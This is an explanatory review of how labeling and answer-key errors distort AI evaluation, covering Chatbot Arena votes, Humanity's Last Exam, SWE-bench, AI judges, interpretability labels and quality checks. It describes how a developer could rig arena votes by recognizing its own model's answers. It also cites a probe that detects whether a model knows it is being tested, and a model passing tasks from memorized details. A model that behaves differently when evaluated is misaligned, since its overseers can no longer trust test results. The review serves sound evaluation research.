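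Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, took about 55,000 of the site's public votes on 64 models and assumed they were all correct. To simulate careless visitors, they replaced some votes with random ones. They also simulated a dishonest developer that recognizes its own model's answers and always votes for them. The table shows what happened to the ranks of three small models:

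| Model | Original rank | With 10% careless votes | With 10% dishonest votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 21 | 21 | 17 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct | 36 | 41 | 29 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 39 | 34 | 28 |

When 10% of votes were careless, two of the three models moved five places, one up and one down. At 5%, no model moved more than two places. Making 10% of votes random reverses only about 5% of them, which should hardly change the order if there are enough votes. The three models together appeared in less than 10% of the comparisons, so chance may explain much of the movement. Zhao and colleagues had no way to estimate how many real votes are careless.

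Dishonest votes all push in the same direction, and in the simulation they raised the three models by four to eleven places. The simulation assumes that the developer can influence 10% of the votes, which might be possible because the site shows new models more often. The researchers could easily recognize the model by checking whether each word of an answer was one it would have considered likely. This method identified 91% to 100% of the model's own answers and wrongly attributed 10% to 13% of other models' answers to it. In October 2024, the researchers also used a program to cast 100 votes on the live site, and its bot detection did not stop them. They voted for a tie every time to avoid distorting the ranking.

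First place can depend on far fewer votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, searched for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top-ranked model. On Chatbot Arena, removing only two of 57,477 votes replaced one version of GPT-4 with another in first place.

Both votes were surprising defeats, in which the second-place version lost to the models ranked 43rd and 45th. In the Bradley–Terry formula, a result shifts a model's score roughly in proportion to the difference between the result and the predicted probability. That difference is 0.5 when a model loses to an equal opponent and 0.95 when it loses to one it had a 95% chance of beating. A visitor who clicks the wrong button therefore distorts the scores most when the choice should have been easy.

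Huang and colleagues looked for the worst case, and removing two votes at random would almost certainly change nothing. They also applied the method to other rankings, including one of basketball teams:

| Ranking | Who decided each result | Results removed to change first place |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors | 2 of 57,477 (0.003%) |
| NBA basketball | The game itself | 17 of 109,892 (0.02%) |
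| Vision Arena | Visitors | 28 of 29,845 (0.09%) |
| Webdev Arena | Visitors | 18 of 10,501 (0.17%) |
| Search Arena | Visitors | 61 of 24,469 (0.25%) |
| MT-bench | Experts | 92 of 3,355 (2.74%) |

Rankings based on basketball games are also fragile, even though nobody mislabels the winners. A fragile first place therefore shows that the top two competitors are close, and isn't evidence of careless voting. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench's ranking is more robust because experts judged answers to carefully written questions. But that ranking also included only six models, and the leader may have been further ahead.

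Chatbot Arena also publishes a ranking that takes margins of error into account. Huang and colleagues found that removing a few votes could make a model lose its place as sole leader in such rankings too.

Judging by their defenses, Chatbot Arena's operators worry more about deliberate manipulation than carelessness. Huang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Min and colleagues in which a few hundred false votes among 1.7 million changed the top ranks. Some of the site's creators coauthored another 2025 study, led by Yangsibo Huang, that proposes requiring users to log in, limiting how fast they can vote, and detecting malicious votes. According to Zhao and colleagues, the site already limited daily votes from each internet address and looked for visitors with unusual voting patterns. A visitor who means no harm but votes without reading the answers would probably pass all these checks.

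### Grades on open-ended answers

Careful graders also disagree, which makes careless ones hard to find. Zhao and colleagues recruited four computer science students to grade answers to questions such as how to improve the education system. The students had clear guidelines and unlimited time, and they could ask questions. They graded features such as reasoning, organization and writing style separately. Their agreement, measured by a version of kappa for more than two people, ranged from −0.12 to 0.27, where 0 is the level expected by chance.

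A developer that removed graders for disagreeing with their colleagues could therefore lose conscientious people. Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing how each grader ranks the models overall instead, because people who disagree about individual answers tend to agree more about which model is better. This comparison works only for people who have graded many answers.

Random grading errors pull a model's measured win rate toward 50%. Graders preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. If errors had reversed 10% of those grades at random, InstructGPT's true win rate would have been (0.85 − 0.10) / 0.80, or about 94%. The errors would have shrunk InstructGPT's measured lead without changing which model won.

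A habit that graders share can create a lead where there is none. Suppose two models are equally good, but one uses lists in 80% of its answers and the other in 20%. When only one answer has a list, graders choose it 60% of the time. The first model has the only list in 64% of comparisons and the second in 4%, so the first model wins:

0.64 × 60% + 0.04 × 40% + 0.32 × 50% = 56%

With 1,000 comparisons, the margin of error is about three percentage points, so the developer would conclude that the first model is better.

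### Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam

People write and check answer keys, even though a key looks more objective than a vote. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected difficult questions from specialists in many fields. Reviewers checked the questions, but their instructions allowed them to skip fully verifying an answer if this would take more than five minutes.

FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for scientific research, reported that published research contradicted 29% of the answers to the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. Phan and colleagues then ran their own review and found that experts disputed about 18% of questions in biology, chemistry and health, and 15.4% across the exam. The 18% becomes 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to count a question as disputed, so part of the gap between the two reviews comes from how they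 counted.

A dissenting expert may be wrong, so disagreement does not always indicate an error. But a separate check in physics gave a similar figure. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 questions that required several steps of reasoning and found 16 whose official answer was incorrect or physically impossible.

The organizers probably made the problem worse by accepting only questions for which leading models failed to give the official answer. A model that answers correctly will nearly always be marked wrong when the official answer is wrong. Suppose 5% of the questions that specialists write have wrong official answers, and models can solve 80% of the rest. Out of 100 questions, the organizers would accept 19 with right answers and all five with wrong answers. The share of wrong answers would rise from 5% to 21% without any reviewer making a mistake.

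The protocol seems mostly to blame, because it allowed reviewers to leave long calculations unchecked. Reviewers who approved ambiguous questions did break a rule, since the guidelines required a single, objectively correct answer, but the published error rates do not separate these cases from answers that nobody had to check.

In *HLE-Verified* (2026), an attempt to repair the exam, reviewers confirmed 668 questions as correct and revised another 1,143. Two experts independently repaired each faulty question, a model checked the repairs for consistency, and experts made the final decision. On average, eight leading models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the new version. Some faults were in the wording of the question, so the 1,143 revisions are not a count of wrong answers. Scores might also have risen partly because the questions became clearer or easier, and not only because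 wrong answers were corrected.

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists HLE-Diamond, a refined edition of Humanity's Last Exam, among the tests in the firm's current index of model ability. The refined edition should contain fewer errors, but someone has to check a fresh sample of it to find out how many remain.

### Faults that reviewers missed in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, also a refined version, still contained many faults. Each task in the original SWE-bench gives a model a bug report from an open-source software project, and the model writes a fix without seeing the tests that will grade it. Some of these tests reject correct fixes, for example by requiring the exact wording of a warning that the bug report never mentions.

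OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an unusually careful review. OpenAI hired 93 software developers, who first had to pass a test based on 50 tasks its own engineers had labeled. Three developers independently rated each of 1,699 tasks from 0 to 3 on how unclear the bug report was and how likely the tests were to reject a valid fix. OpenAI removed a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or 3 on either question, or reported another major problem. This eliminated 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI chose 500 of the rest. Epoch AI, a research group, later estimated that only 5% to 10% of the 500 were faulty, partly because three people had reviewed each one.

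OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved. They found serious faults in 82 of these tasks (59.4%). Those 82 make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark, so the share of faulty tasks is at least that high, and higher if any of the unexamined tasks are also faulty.

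In one task, the tests require a function named "get_annotation", but the bug report does not mention that name, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In another task, the tests cover three separate bugs, but the model receives a description of only one.

This comes closer to reviewer failure than the errors in Humanity's Last Exam, because the 2024 guidelines required reviewers to judge whether the tests would reject valid fixes. OpenAI doesn't explain why the reviewers missed these faults. Some may have noticed a fault and rated it as minor, and many were new to the software they were examining.

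This many faults could remain even if every reviewer was careful. The reviewers removed about 1,160 tasks and passed about 539. If all the removed tasks were faulty, and each reviewer independently had a 60% chance of noticing a fault, all three would miss 0.4³, or 6.4%, of the faulty tasks. About 79 faulty tasks would then remain among the 539, or 15%, which is close to what the audit found. OpenAI thought that some of the removed tasks were fine. If so, each reviewer must have caught fewer than 60% of the faults.

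The faulty tests also made the benchmark partly a measure of memorization. If 82 tasks are nearly impossible to pass honestly, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The best models had reached 80.9% by February 2026, partly because they had memorized details of the software in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting name that the bug report did not mention, and GPT-5.2 had memorized it from the project's release notes. A model that had never seen the project would have had to guess the name.

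OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. Software first flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated each one, and a researcher reviewed their findings and judged 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) to be broken. In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task, and this review identified 249 broken tasks (34.1%).

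Some of these faults don't lower a model's score. The best models pass 80.3% of the tasks, so if 30% are broken, they must be passing some of the broken ones. Some tests are too weak and accept incomplete fixes. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. Labelers did not cause most of these problems, since programmers wrote many of the tests to check one particular change, long before anyone used them to grade AI.

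### How label errors cap an AI judge's score

Developers increasingly use one model to grade another, and often validate this AI judge by comparing its decisions with human labels. Zhao and colleagues note that high correlation with Chatbot Arena's rankings is cited as evidence that several popular automatic benchmarks, including AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, are accurate. If the human labels contain errors, this comparison underrates a good judge.

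Suppose a judge chooses the better of two answers 95% of the time, and the human labels are wrong 10% of the time. If the errors are independent, the judge matches the label when both are right or both are wrong:

0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86

The judge appears to be only 86% accurate. Even a perfect judge would score just 90%, because it would disagree with every wrong label. A developer that knows the label error rate, e, can recover the true accuracy as long as the errors are independent:

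true accuracy = (apparent accuracy − e) / (1 − 2e)

Here that gives (0.86 − 0.10) / 0.80, or 95%. The correction fails when the judge and the labelers make the same mistakes. Both might prefer longer answers, for example, or miss the same false date. If j is the judge's error rate and s is the share of items on which both are wrong, then:

apparent accuracy = 1 − j − e + 2s

Independent errors give s = 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%, and the apparent accuracy is again 86%. The more the errors overlap, the better the judge looks:

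| Judge's true accuracy | Where the judge makes its errors | Apparent accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | Nowhere | 90% |
| 95% | Independently of the labelers | 86% |
| 95% | Only where the labelers are also wrong | 95% |
| 90% | Exactly where the labelers are wrong | 100% |

The least accurate judge in the table gets the highest score, and the perfect judge scores lower than two of the others. A judge that scores above 90% here must make some of the same errors as the labelers, unless the labels are more accurate than the developer thinks.

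Many developers would respond by rechecking the items on which the judge and the labels disagree. This misses the errors that the judge and the labels share. In the third row, they disagree on 5% of items, and the judge is right on all of them. A developer that corrected only those labels would conclude that the judge was perfect, when it is wrong on another 5%. To find those errors, the developer also has to recheck some items on which the judge and the labels agree.

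OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified has a similar limitation. It examined tasks that a model often failed, so it was likely to find tests that reject correct fixes. It could easily have missed tests that accept incorrect fixes, because the model would have passed those.

FutureHouse found a possible error in Humanity's Last Exam that AI research tools often share. The question asks how long a single-dose ampoule can be used after opening in a sterile environment. The official answer is one hour, but FutureHouse and an independent expert read the pharmacy standard as requiring immediate use, with the one-hour limit applying only to vials. The official answer may have come from a misleading slide online. AI research tools often find the same slide and give the same answer, which counts as correct on the exam.

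### When training and test labels share a mistake

The overlap is probably largest when the same labelers, working from the same guidelines, supply both the training and test labels. In the earlier voting example, labelers misread the guidelines on 15% of items. With nine voters per item, the majority label was right on 98% of the ordinary items but only 2% of the misread ones.

Suppose a developer uses labels like these to test two reward models. One follows the guidelines perfectly. The other learned the misreading from its training labels, so it is wrong on every misread item and right on all the others.

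| Reward model | True accuracy | Score with one labeler per item | Score with nine voters per item |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Follows the guidelines | 100% | 71% | 84% |
| Learned the misreading | 85% | 80% | 98% |

The worse model wins by 9 points when one person labels each item and by 14 points when nine people do, because extra labelers' votes make the misreading more consistent.

If a developer discovered the misreading and corrected only the training labels, its model's score would fall from 98% to 84%. The developer might reasonably conclude that the correction had failed and go back to the faulty labels. It would see the improvement only if it corrected the test labels as well.

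Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT with labelers who had not produced its training data, but this only partly solves the problem, because a gap in the guidelines can mislead both groups. Public votes carry a related risk, because developers use Chatbot Arena votes both to train reward models and to compare finished language models. If voters tend to prefer confident answers, a model trained on their votes may become more confident and rise in the ranking for that reason.

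Measures that don't depend on preferences, such as the count of copied sentences in OpenAI's 2019 summarization project, can reveal what labelers miss.

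## How do labeling errors distort interpretability labels?

Wrong interpretability labels can mislead researchers about how a network works and, in some designs, also make the network perform worse. The most direct evidence comes from *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, in which Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) flipped 10% of the labels in a set of bird photographs. A model trained on the altered labels identified 57.7% of birds correctly, compared with 74.3% for a model trained on the original labels.

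Those errors were artificial. Many of the known problems with people's descriptions of parts of a network come from what the instructions ask for. None of the studies below measured how often labelers broke a rule.

What labelers do depends on what the researchers want to interpret:

- A neuron is a single unit of a network, and its output is called its activation. Labelers look at the inputs that activate it most and describe them.
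- A sparse autoencoder is a second network that splits a model's activations into many features, ideally with one meaning each. Labelers describe a feature or rate how interpretable it is.
- A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property, such as whether a statement is true, from a model's activations. Labelers mark which training examples have the property.
- A concept bottleneck model predicts concepts, such as wing color, and then uses only those concepts to choose its answer. Labelers mark which concepts apply to each training image.

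### Describing what a neuron responds to

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) collected descriptions of about 20,000 neurons in seven vision models. For each neuron, three MTurk workers saw the 15 images that activated it most, with the relevant regions highlighted, and each wrote a one-sentence description. To qualify, workers needed a 95% acceptance rate on at least 100 earlier tasks and had to pick the best description for each of two sample neurons. Each description took about 30 seconds and paid 8 cents.

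The workers' descriptions of the same neuron were not very similar. Average agreement ranged from 0.17 to 0.27 across the seven models on BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the meaning of two texts and gives identical texts a score of 1. For one neuron, the three descriptions were "long, thin objects", "brown snakes" and "chains, poles and animals".

The instructions probably caused some of this variation. They told workers to "summarize everything shown inside the highlighted regions", which might be one thing or several. Elsewhere, the researchers say the task was to describe what the regions have in common. The worker who listed chains, poles and animals followed the instructions, but "long, thin objects" is closer to what the researchers wanted. The qualification test could not reveal this problem because workers only had to recognize a good description, not write one.

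The researchers trained a model on these descriptions and used it to describe new neurons. In one application, they checked whether image classifiers trained on photographs with blurred faces still had neurons for faces. They searched the generated descriptions for words such as "face" and "nose", and found 142 face neurons, compared with 213 in classifiers trained on ordinary photographs. If the model had learned to describe some face neurons as "round objects", the search would have missed them.

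### Checking a description against more images

Researchers can test a description of a neuron by asking people whether the described concept appears in other images, then comparing the answers with the neuron's activations. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) measured an error rate of roughly 13% for such answers on MTurk. That figure includes wrong answers from any cause, so it doesn't measure how often labelers departed from their instructions.

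An error rate of 13% can make a correct description of a neuron look wrong when the concept is rare. Suppose a neuron responds to every dog and nothing else, and 100 of 10,000 images show a dog. If workers mislabel 13% of the images with dogs and 13% of those without, they will mark 87 images with dogs and 1,287 without as showing a dog. The neuron responds to only 6% of the images marked as dogs, so "dog" looks like a very poor description of the neuron even though the description is perfect.

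| Workers voting on each image | Share of images marked "dog" that activate the neuron |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 6% |
| 3 | 17% |
| 9 | 77% |

Even with nine independent votes per image, nearly a quarter of the marks are wrong. The calculation probably overstates this share, since workers may miss a small dog more often than they report one that isn't there. But it shows why an error rate that seems tolerable for common concepts can make the test useless for rare ones.

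### Rating how interpretable a feature is

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) asked people to describe features and neurons from a small language model and rate their interpretability from 0 to 100. Randomly chosen features averaged 52.8 and randomly chosen neurons 32.6. The paper calls the raters crowdworkers, but they were machine learning researchers interested in AI safety, recruited through a Slack channel. It doesn't report how many people rated each feature or how much they agreed.

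The raters often described the topic of the passages, such as "text about politics", and overlooked grammatical patterns, such as "plural nouns". Marks and colleagues treat this as a flaw in the study's design and suggest trying different instructions.

A mistake like this can also affect work that uses the label. In another experiment, Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell nurses from professors by their biographies, using data in which gender perfectly predicted profession. The classifier relied mostly on gender. A person then judged which features had nothing to do with profession, and the researchers removed them. The classifier's accuracy on gender-balanced data rose from 61.9% to 88.5%. One of the removed features responds to words about women in women's biographies. Someone who had labeled it by topic, as "biographies", might have left it in.

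Other researchers have used human ratings to compare types of autoencoder. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) asked experts whether features were interpretable and scored "yes" as 2, "maybe" as 1 and "no" as 0. Five people rated 150 features from one language model and seven rated 192 from another. The paper's account of the study doesn't specify whether the raters included its authors.

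Each feature got only one rating, so agreement between raters can't be calculated. But every rater judged features from both the new and the older type without knowing which was which, so a strict rater lowered both scores. The new type scored 0.13 higher, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. Careless ratings would have shrunk any real difference, as they do with win rates.

A later comparison of three types of sparse autoencoder, including JumpReLU, again used one rating per feature. Five raters gave 405 ratings and found the three types about equally interpretable. They saw examples from the full range of a feature's activations, whereas the earlier raters concentrated on the strongest. This change was sensible because a feature can seem coherent in its strongest examples but respond to unrelated things at weaker activations.

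Agreement can be high when the question is narrower. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that explains features and had two researchers judge its explanations of 40 features. Neither researcher saw the other's ratings or the automated scores. On a pass-or-fail basis, one researcher matched the automated score on 38 features and the other on 37, so the two agreed with each other on at least 35.

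The agent's results also suggest a gap in the usual instructions. A feature may activate on words about cats, while strengthening it makes the model more likely to write "cute" and "lovely". Liu and colleagues found that what activates a feature differed in meaning from its effect on the output for 70.7% of the features for which they had reliable explanations of both. A labeler who correctly describes what activates such a feature can still mislead readers about what it does.

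### One label for 101 features

*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) reanalyzed 722 labeled features released with *Sparse Feature Circuits*. An expert who helped create the dataset wrote the labels, which averaged three words. There were only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the features shared a label with at least one other feature. The label "plural nouns" covered 101 features. McCann calculates that someone who knows only a feature's label still has, in effect, about seven features to choose from.

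This is weak evidence of labeler failure, because all 101 features may respond to plural nouns. Marks and colleagues describe the task as labeling each feature by what it activates on or causes to happen, which doesn't require labels to be unique. The labeler also noticed differences among the "plural nouns" features, adding optional notes to some of them such as "algebra contexts" or "multiple languages". McCann blames the labeling scheme rather than the labeler.

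The 82.1% figure probably doesn't apply to features in general. Marks and colleagues studied how models match verbs to their subjects, so they picked out many features that respond to singular and plural words. Randomly chosen features would probably have more varied labels. On the other hand, McCann counted labels as shared only if their wording was identical. "Promotes plural verbs", "predicts plural verbs" and "promotes plural verb forms" count as three labels, though they mean almost the same thing. McCann's feature counts for the two models, 470 and 277, also add up to 747 rather than 722, but the discrepancy is too small to change the overall result.

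Several features can share a label without harm, since a model may represent the same concept in several layers. But when someone writes that a model uses "the plural nouns feature", a reader who wants to find it or switch it off can't tell which feature is meant. The usual test of a label is how well it predicts when the feature activates. This test can't reveal the problem, because two features that activate on the same texts and have the same label get the same score.

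McCann proposes a test of whether a label distinguishes its feature from similar ones. A judge reads two texts, one that activates only the labeled feature and one that activates only a similar feature, and decides which fits the label better. If the label is "plural nouns" and both features respond to plural nouns, the judge can only guess, and the label scores about 50%. With eight similar features and four pairs of texts for each, testing one label takes 32 comparisons.

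It would take less work to divide a label's ordinary score by the number of features that share the label. Even a perfect score for "plural nouns" would then fall below 1%. This seems too harsh a penalty for a true label, and a labeler could avoid it by changing a word. McCann did not try the 32-comparison test on real features, so it is unclear how many labels would fail it. A developer could also ask labelers to say how each feature differs from its closest neighbors.

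### What happens when concept labels are wrong

Park and colleagues ran the clearest test of cause and effect, because they trained otherwise identical models on labels with different error rates. Their dataset covered 200 bird species and 112 yes-or-no concepts, such as whether the bird has a gray back. They flipped each concept label independently with a fixed probability and replaced the same share of species labels with random ones. When they tested the two kinds of error separately, the concept errors caused nearly all the damage.

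| Labels changed | Birds identified correctly | Concepts predicted correctly | Birds identified correctly after a person corrects every concept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 74.3% | 96.5% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 57.7% | 93.8% | 98.4% |
| 20% | 50.3% | 91.6% | 95.7% |
| 30% | 23.3% | 89.1% | 89.4% |
| 40% | 4.0% | 85.4% | 53.1% |

The model predicts 112 concepts for each bird. When its concept accuracy drops from 96.5% to 85.4%, the number it gets wrong per bird rises from about four to about 16, which is enough to confuse one species with another.

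The model's internal representations also became harder to interpret. Park and colleagues scored how well the representations aligned with the true concepts. The score fell from 84.3% with the original labels to 71.8% with 20% of the labels changed and 58.4% with 40% changed.

One attraction of these models is that an expert can correct a concept and see the answer change. But with 40% of labels changed, the model did worse even after all 112 concepts were corrected than the original model did without any corrections (last column of the table). The part of the model that predicts species from concepts had also learned from the wrong labels. For one sparrow, it had almost stopped using the gray back that should help identify the bird.

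### Which concepts suffered most

Accuracy fell much more for some concepts than for others, even though the errors were spread evenly over them. Park and colleagues call a concept susceptible if its accuracy fell by more than the average, as it did for about 23% of concepts. With 40% of labels changed, the model's accuracy was 39.6% on susceptible concepts and 98.6% on the rest. Grouping concepts by how much their accuracy fell guarantees some gap, but a similar set of concepts was susceptible each time the researchers repeated the experiment with new random errors. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts with the most influence on the model's predictions were all susceptible.

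Rarity may be part of the reason. If a concept applies to 10% of images and 40% of its labels, positive and negative alike, are flipped, 42% of images will be labeled as having the concept, and only one in seven of those labels will be right. At the same error rate, a larger share of a common concept's positive labels will be right.

The effect also depends on the task. On a second dataset, with 50 kinds of animal, accuracy fell only from 86.5% to 82.3% when 20% of labels were wrong, but to 41.9% when 40% were. Telling apart the 200 bird species in the first dataset probably depends more on fine details than telling apart these animals does.

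The most misleading results came from training both parts of the model together. With 40% of labels changed, this version still identified 81.7% of the animals, but only 57.4% of its concepts were right, which is little better than chance. A developer who checked only the final answers would see a good classifier and might trust its explanations.

### How well the remedy works

Park and colleagues combined two remedies. The first, sharpness-aware minimization, trains a model toward weights that can change slightly without increasing its errors much. With 20% of labels changed, it raised accuracy on the birds from 50.3% to 54.2%.

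The second remedy is to have a person correct the concepts that the model is least certain about each time it classifies an image. Ten such corrections per bird image raised accuracy from 50.3% to 82.0% without the special training, and to 85.1% with it. Ten corrections chosen at random reached only 65.6% even with the special training, so most of the improvement came from choosing the right concepts to correct. With 40% of labels changed, accuracy was only 12.4% even with both remedies.

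The second remedy needs someone who can label concepts correctly for every new image. A developer who has such people might do better to have them fix the training labels instead.

Real labelers' mistakes would not be spread so evenly. The 13% error rate on MTurk falls within the range Park and colleagues tested, but people probably make more mistakes on concepts that are hard to see. They also tested random errors within groups of related concepts, such as wing colors, and found similar damage. Those errors are more realistic, but they still don't represent a labeler who misreads the guidelines and marks every gray wing as white. If the test labels contained the same mistake, measuring accuracy would not reveal it, as with a reward model.

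### What a mislabeled training set does to a probe

Researchers use probes to look for truthfulness, hallucinations, refusals and uncertainty in language models, according to *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026). A simple way to build a probe is to average the activations for examples with a property, then subtract the average for examples without it. This gives a direction, and the further a new input's activations lie along it, the more likely the input is to have the property. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) used this method to detect whether a model was being tested or in ordinary use.

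Random errors hardly affect this method if there are enough examples. If the two groups are the same size, a flip rate of ε multiplies the difference between their means by 1 − 2ε, much as it shrinks a reward model's small margins. With 20% of labels flipped, the difference is 60% as long but points in the same direction. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* rescales every direction, so the shorter length would not matter there. However, the probe needs about 2.8 times as many examples to be as precise as it would be with correct labels, the same factor as for robust DPO.

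Systematic errors change the direction itself. Suppose labelers judge whether statements are true. Half the statements are true, and half of each group is confidently worded. The labelers' only mistake is to mark 40% of the confident falsehoods as true. Only 10% of all labels are wrong, but 58% of the statements marked true are confidently worded, compared with 38% of those marked false.

The probe will therefore respond partly to confidence. If the model represents truth and confidence separately and equally strongly, the probe will give confidence a quarter as much weight as truth. It will then score confident falsehoods as more truthful than hesitant ones, and adding more labels of the same kind won't correct this. If the same number of errors were random, the probe would give confidence no weight.

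Some methods give the same result even if labelers swap the two texts in a pair. *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO* (2024) finds directions linked to toxic language by comparing activations within pairs of toxic and harmless texts. Swapping the texts changes the difference between their activations from t to −t, but the method only uses products of t with itself, so the minus signs cancel. This assumes that toxic and harmless texts have nearly the same average direction, which the researchers found in their data. The method doesn't correct for labelers who mistake rudeness for toxicity, because it would then find a direction for rudeness.

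These results are calculations, and how much they matter in practice depends on how often real labelers err in the same direction. A developer can check for some of these errors. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* compared its probes with simple rules based on prompt length or special tokens, a comparison that would reveal a probe that had learned little beyond those features. To catch the mistake about confidence, a developer would have to test the probe on confident statements that someone had confirmed were false using reliable sources.

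## Which quality-control methods find violations at scale, and what do they miss?

The usual quality checks are worst at finding the most damaging errors, which are those that bias the labels in the same direction. Gold items, repeated items and agreement scores catch most labelers who click at random, but they often miss a careful labeler who has misread one rule.

Checking labels for errors can miss labelers who secretly use AI, because their labels may be correct. Records of how they worked can reveal the AI use, but a check that detects one AI tool often misses another.

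### Gold items

Suppose a developer mixes ten gold items into each labeler's work and removes anyone who gets three or more wrong. For a labeler with an error rate of p, the chance of removal is one minus the chance of making zero, one or two errors:

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ − 10p(1 − p)⁹ − 45p²(1 − p)⁸

Someone who clicks at random between two answers gets half of them wrong and has a 95% chance of being removed. A careful labeler with a 10% error rate has a 7% chance of being removed. If 50 people in a workforce of 1,000 click at random and the other 950 are careful, the test removes about 47 of the random clickers and about 67 of the careful labelers.

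A labeler who is equally careful but always breaks one rule, which governs a tenth of the items, has an error rate of 19% (0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 10%). The test catches only 29% of such labelers. There is a 35% chance that none of the ten gold items involves the rule.

Writing one gold item for each of ten rules doesn't help by itself. The rule-breaker is certain to get one wrong, but the test removes them only if they also slip on at least two of the other nine, which happens 23% of the time. The developer has to write several gold items per rule and count the errors rule by rule:

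| Gold items | Reason for removal | Random clickers removed | Rule-breakers removed | Careful labelers removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 chosen at random | 3 errors | 95% | 29% | 7% |
| 30 chosen at random | 6 errors | Over 99% | 52% | 7% |
| 3 for each of 10 rules | All 3 wrong for any rule | 74% | 100% | 1% |

Adding an overall limit of nine errors to the last test would catch more than 99% of random clickers and still remove only about 1% of careful labelers. The 100% figure is based on rule-breakers who get the rule wrong every time. If they got it wrong 80% of the time, the rule-by-rule count would catch about half of them. Thirty gold items are also a small share of the work for someone who labels thousands of items but a large share for someone who labels 50.

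Checking the results for each gold item can also reveal a misreading that most labelers share. When 80 out of 100 labelers fail the same gold item, either the guidelines are misleading or the answer key is wrong, and removing those labelers would fix neither problem.

Preference comparisons often have no certain answer, which makes gold items harder to find. To find them, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, keep the pairs for which a reward model's predicted preference is furthest from 50%. On most of six preference datasets, the reward model matched the recorded label for more than 90% of the pairs in its most confident tenth.

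They then asked 90 people on Prolific to choose the safer answer in each of nine pairs, two of which were gold items. For half the people, the gold items included an instruction to select a particular answer, like the attention checks common in surveys. The other half saw the same items without the instruction.

| Gold items | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, for people who got both gold items right | Accuracy for people who got at least one wrong |
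| --- | --- | --- |
| Looked like ordinary items | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Said which answer to select | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The realistic gold items separated the two groups by 11 points and the instructed ones by 7. With 45 people in each condition and seven pairs per person, that 4-point difference could easily be chance. Realistic items are probably better, since an instruction to select a particular answer tests only whether someone reads the prompt. But pairs with obvious answers may not reveal that a labeler has misread a rule, because the misreading may matter most on pairs that are not obvious. A reward model can also be confidently wrong if it has learned a bias from earlier labels.

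### Repeated items and expert audits

When two answers are close, a developer can have an expert relabel a sample of each person's work, or show the labeler the same item twice. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, compare the two approaches. They assume that a labeler pays full attention to an item with probability η and otherwise guesses. The chance that two labels match is then:

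- with an expert: ½ + cη/2
- with the labeler's own earlier answer: ½ + (1 − δ)η/2

Here c measures how strongly labelers in general and the expert lean toward the same answer, and δ allows for attentive labelers who change their minds. The value of c is the average of 4(p − ½)(q − ½), where p is the chance that an attentive labeler prefers the first answer and q is the chance that the expert does.

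Suppose both chances are 70% on every pair, which makes c = 0.16. A labeler who always pays attention then matches the expert 58% of the time, and one who guesses on a fifth of the items matches 56.4% of the time. To tell them apart with a 5% risk of error in each direction, the expert would have to relabel roughly 10,000 items per person. With δ = 0.1, the attentive labeler would repeat their own answers 95% of the time and the guessing labeler 86%, so about 110 repeated items would be enough.

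Real datasets also contain clearer pairs, and a better test could make more use of them. Even so, Liu, Wang and colleagues calculate that an ideal test would need 100 to 500 expert-checked labels per person on three public datasets. If a labeler produces 1,000 labels a week, checking that many might save experts little work compared with doing all the labeling themselves, and the experts' labels would need checking too.

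Showing labelers the same item twice reveals guessing, as it did in the PRISM ratings, but it doesn't catch labelers who misread the instructions the same way each time. It also misses a labeler who always clicks the first answer, unless the developer swaps the two answers the second time.

### Does paying for accuracy help?

Developers can also tie pay to these checks. In the Prolific experiment, people who got both gold items right earned a bonus worth half their base pay. Everyone was offered the bonus, so the experiment can't show whether it made anyone more careful.

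In theory, an all-or-nothing bonus has a weakness, because with more gold items luck matters less and a labeler can aim closer to the pass mark while still expecting to be paid. Liu, Wang and colleagues compare pay schemes by how much less a company gains than it would if it could observe effort directly. With n monitored items, this shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) for an all-or-nothing bonus, and to 1/n if pay rises steadily with the score. Quadrupling n therefore cuts the shortfall by a little over half in the first scheme and by three-quarters in the second.

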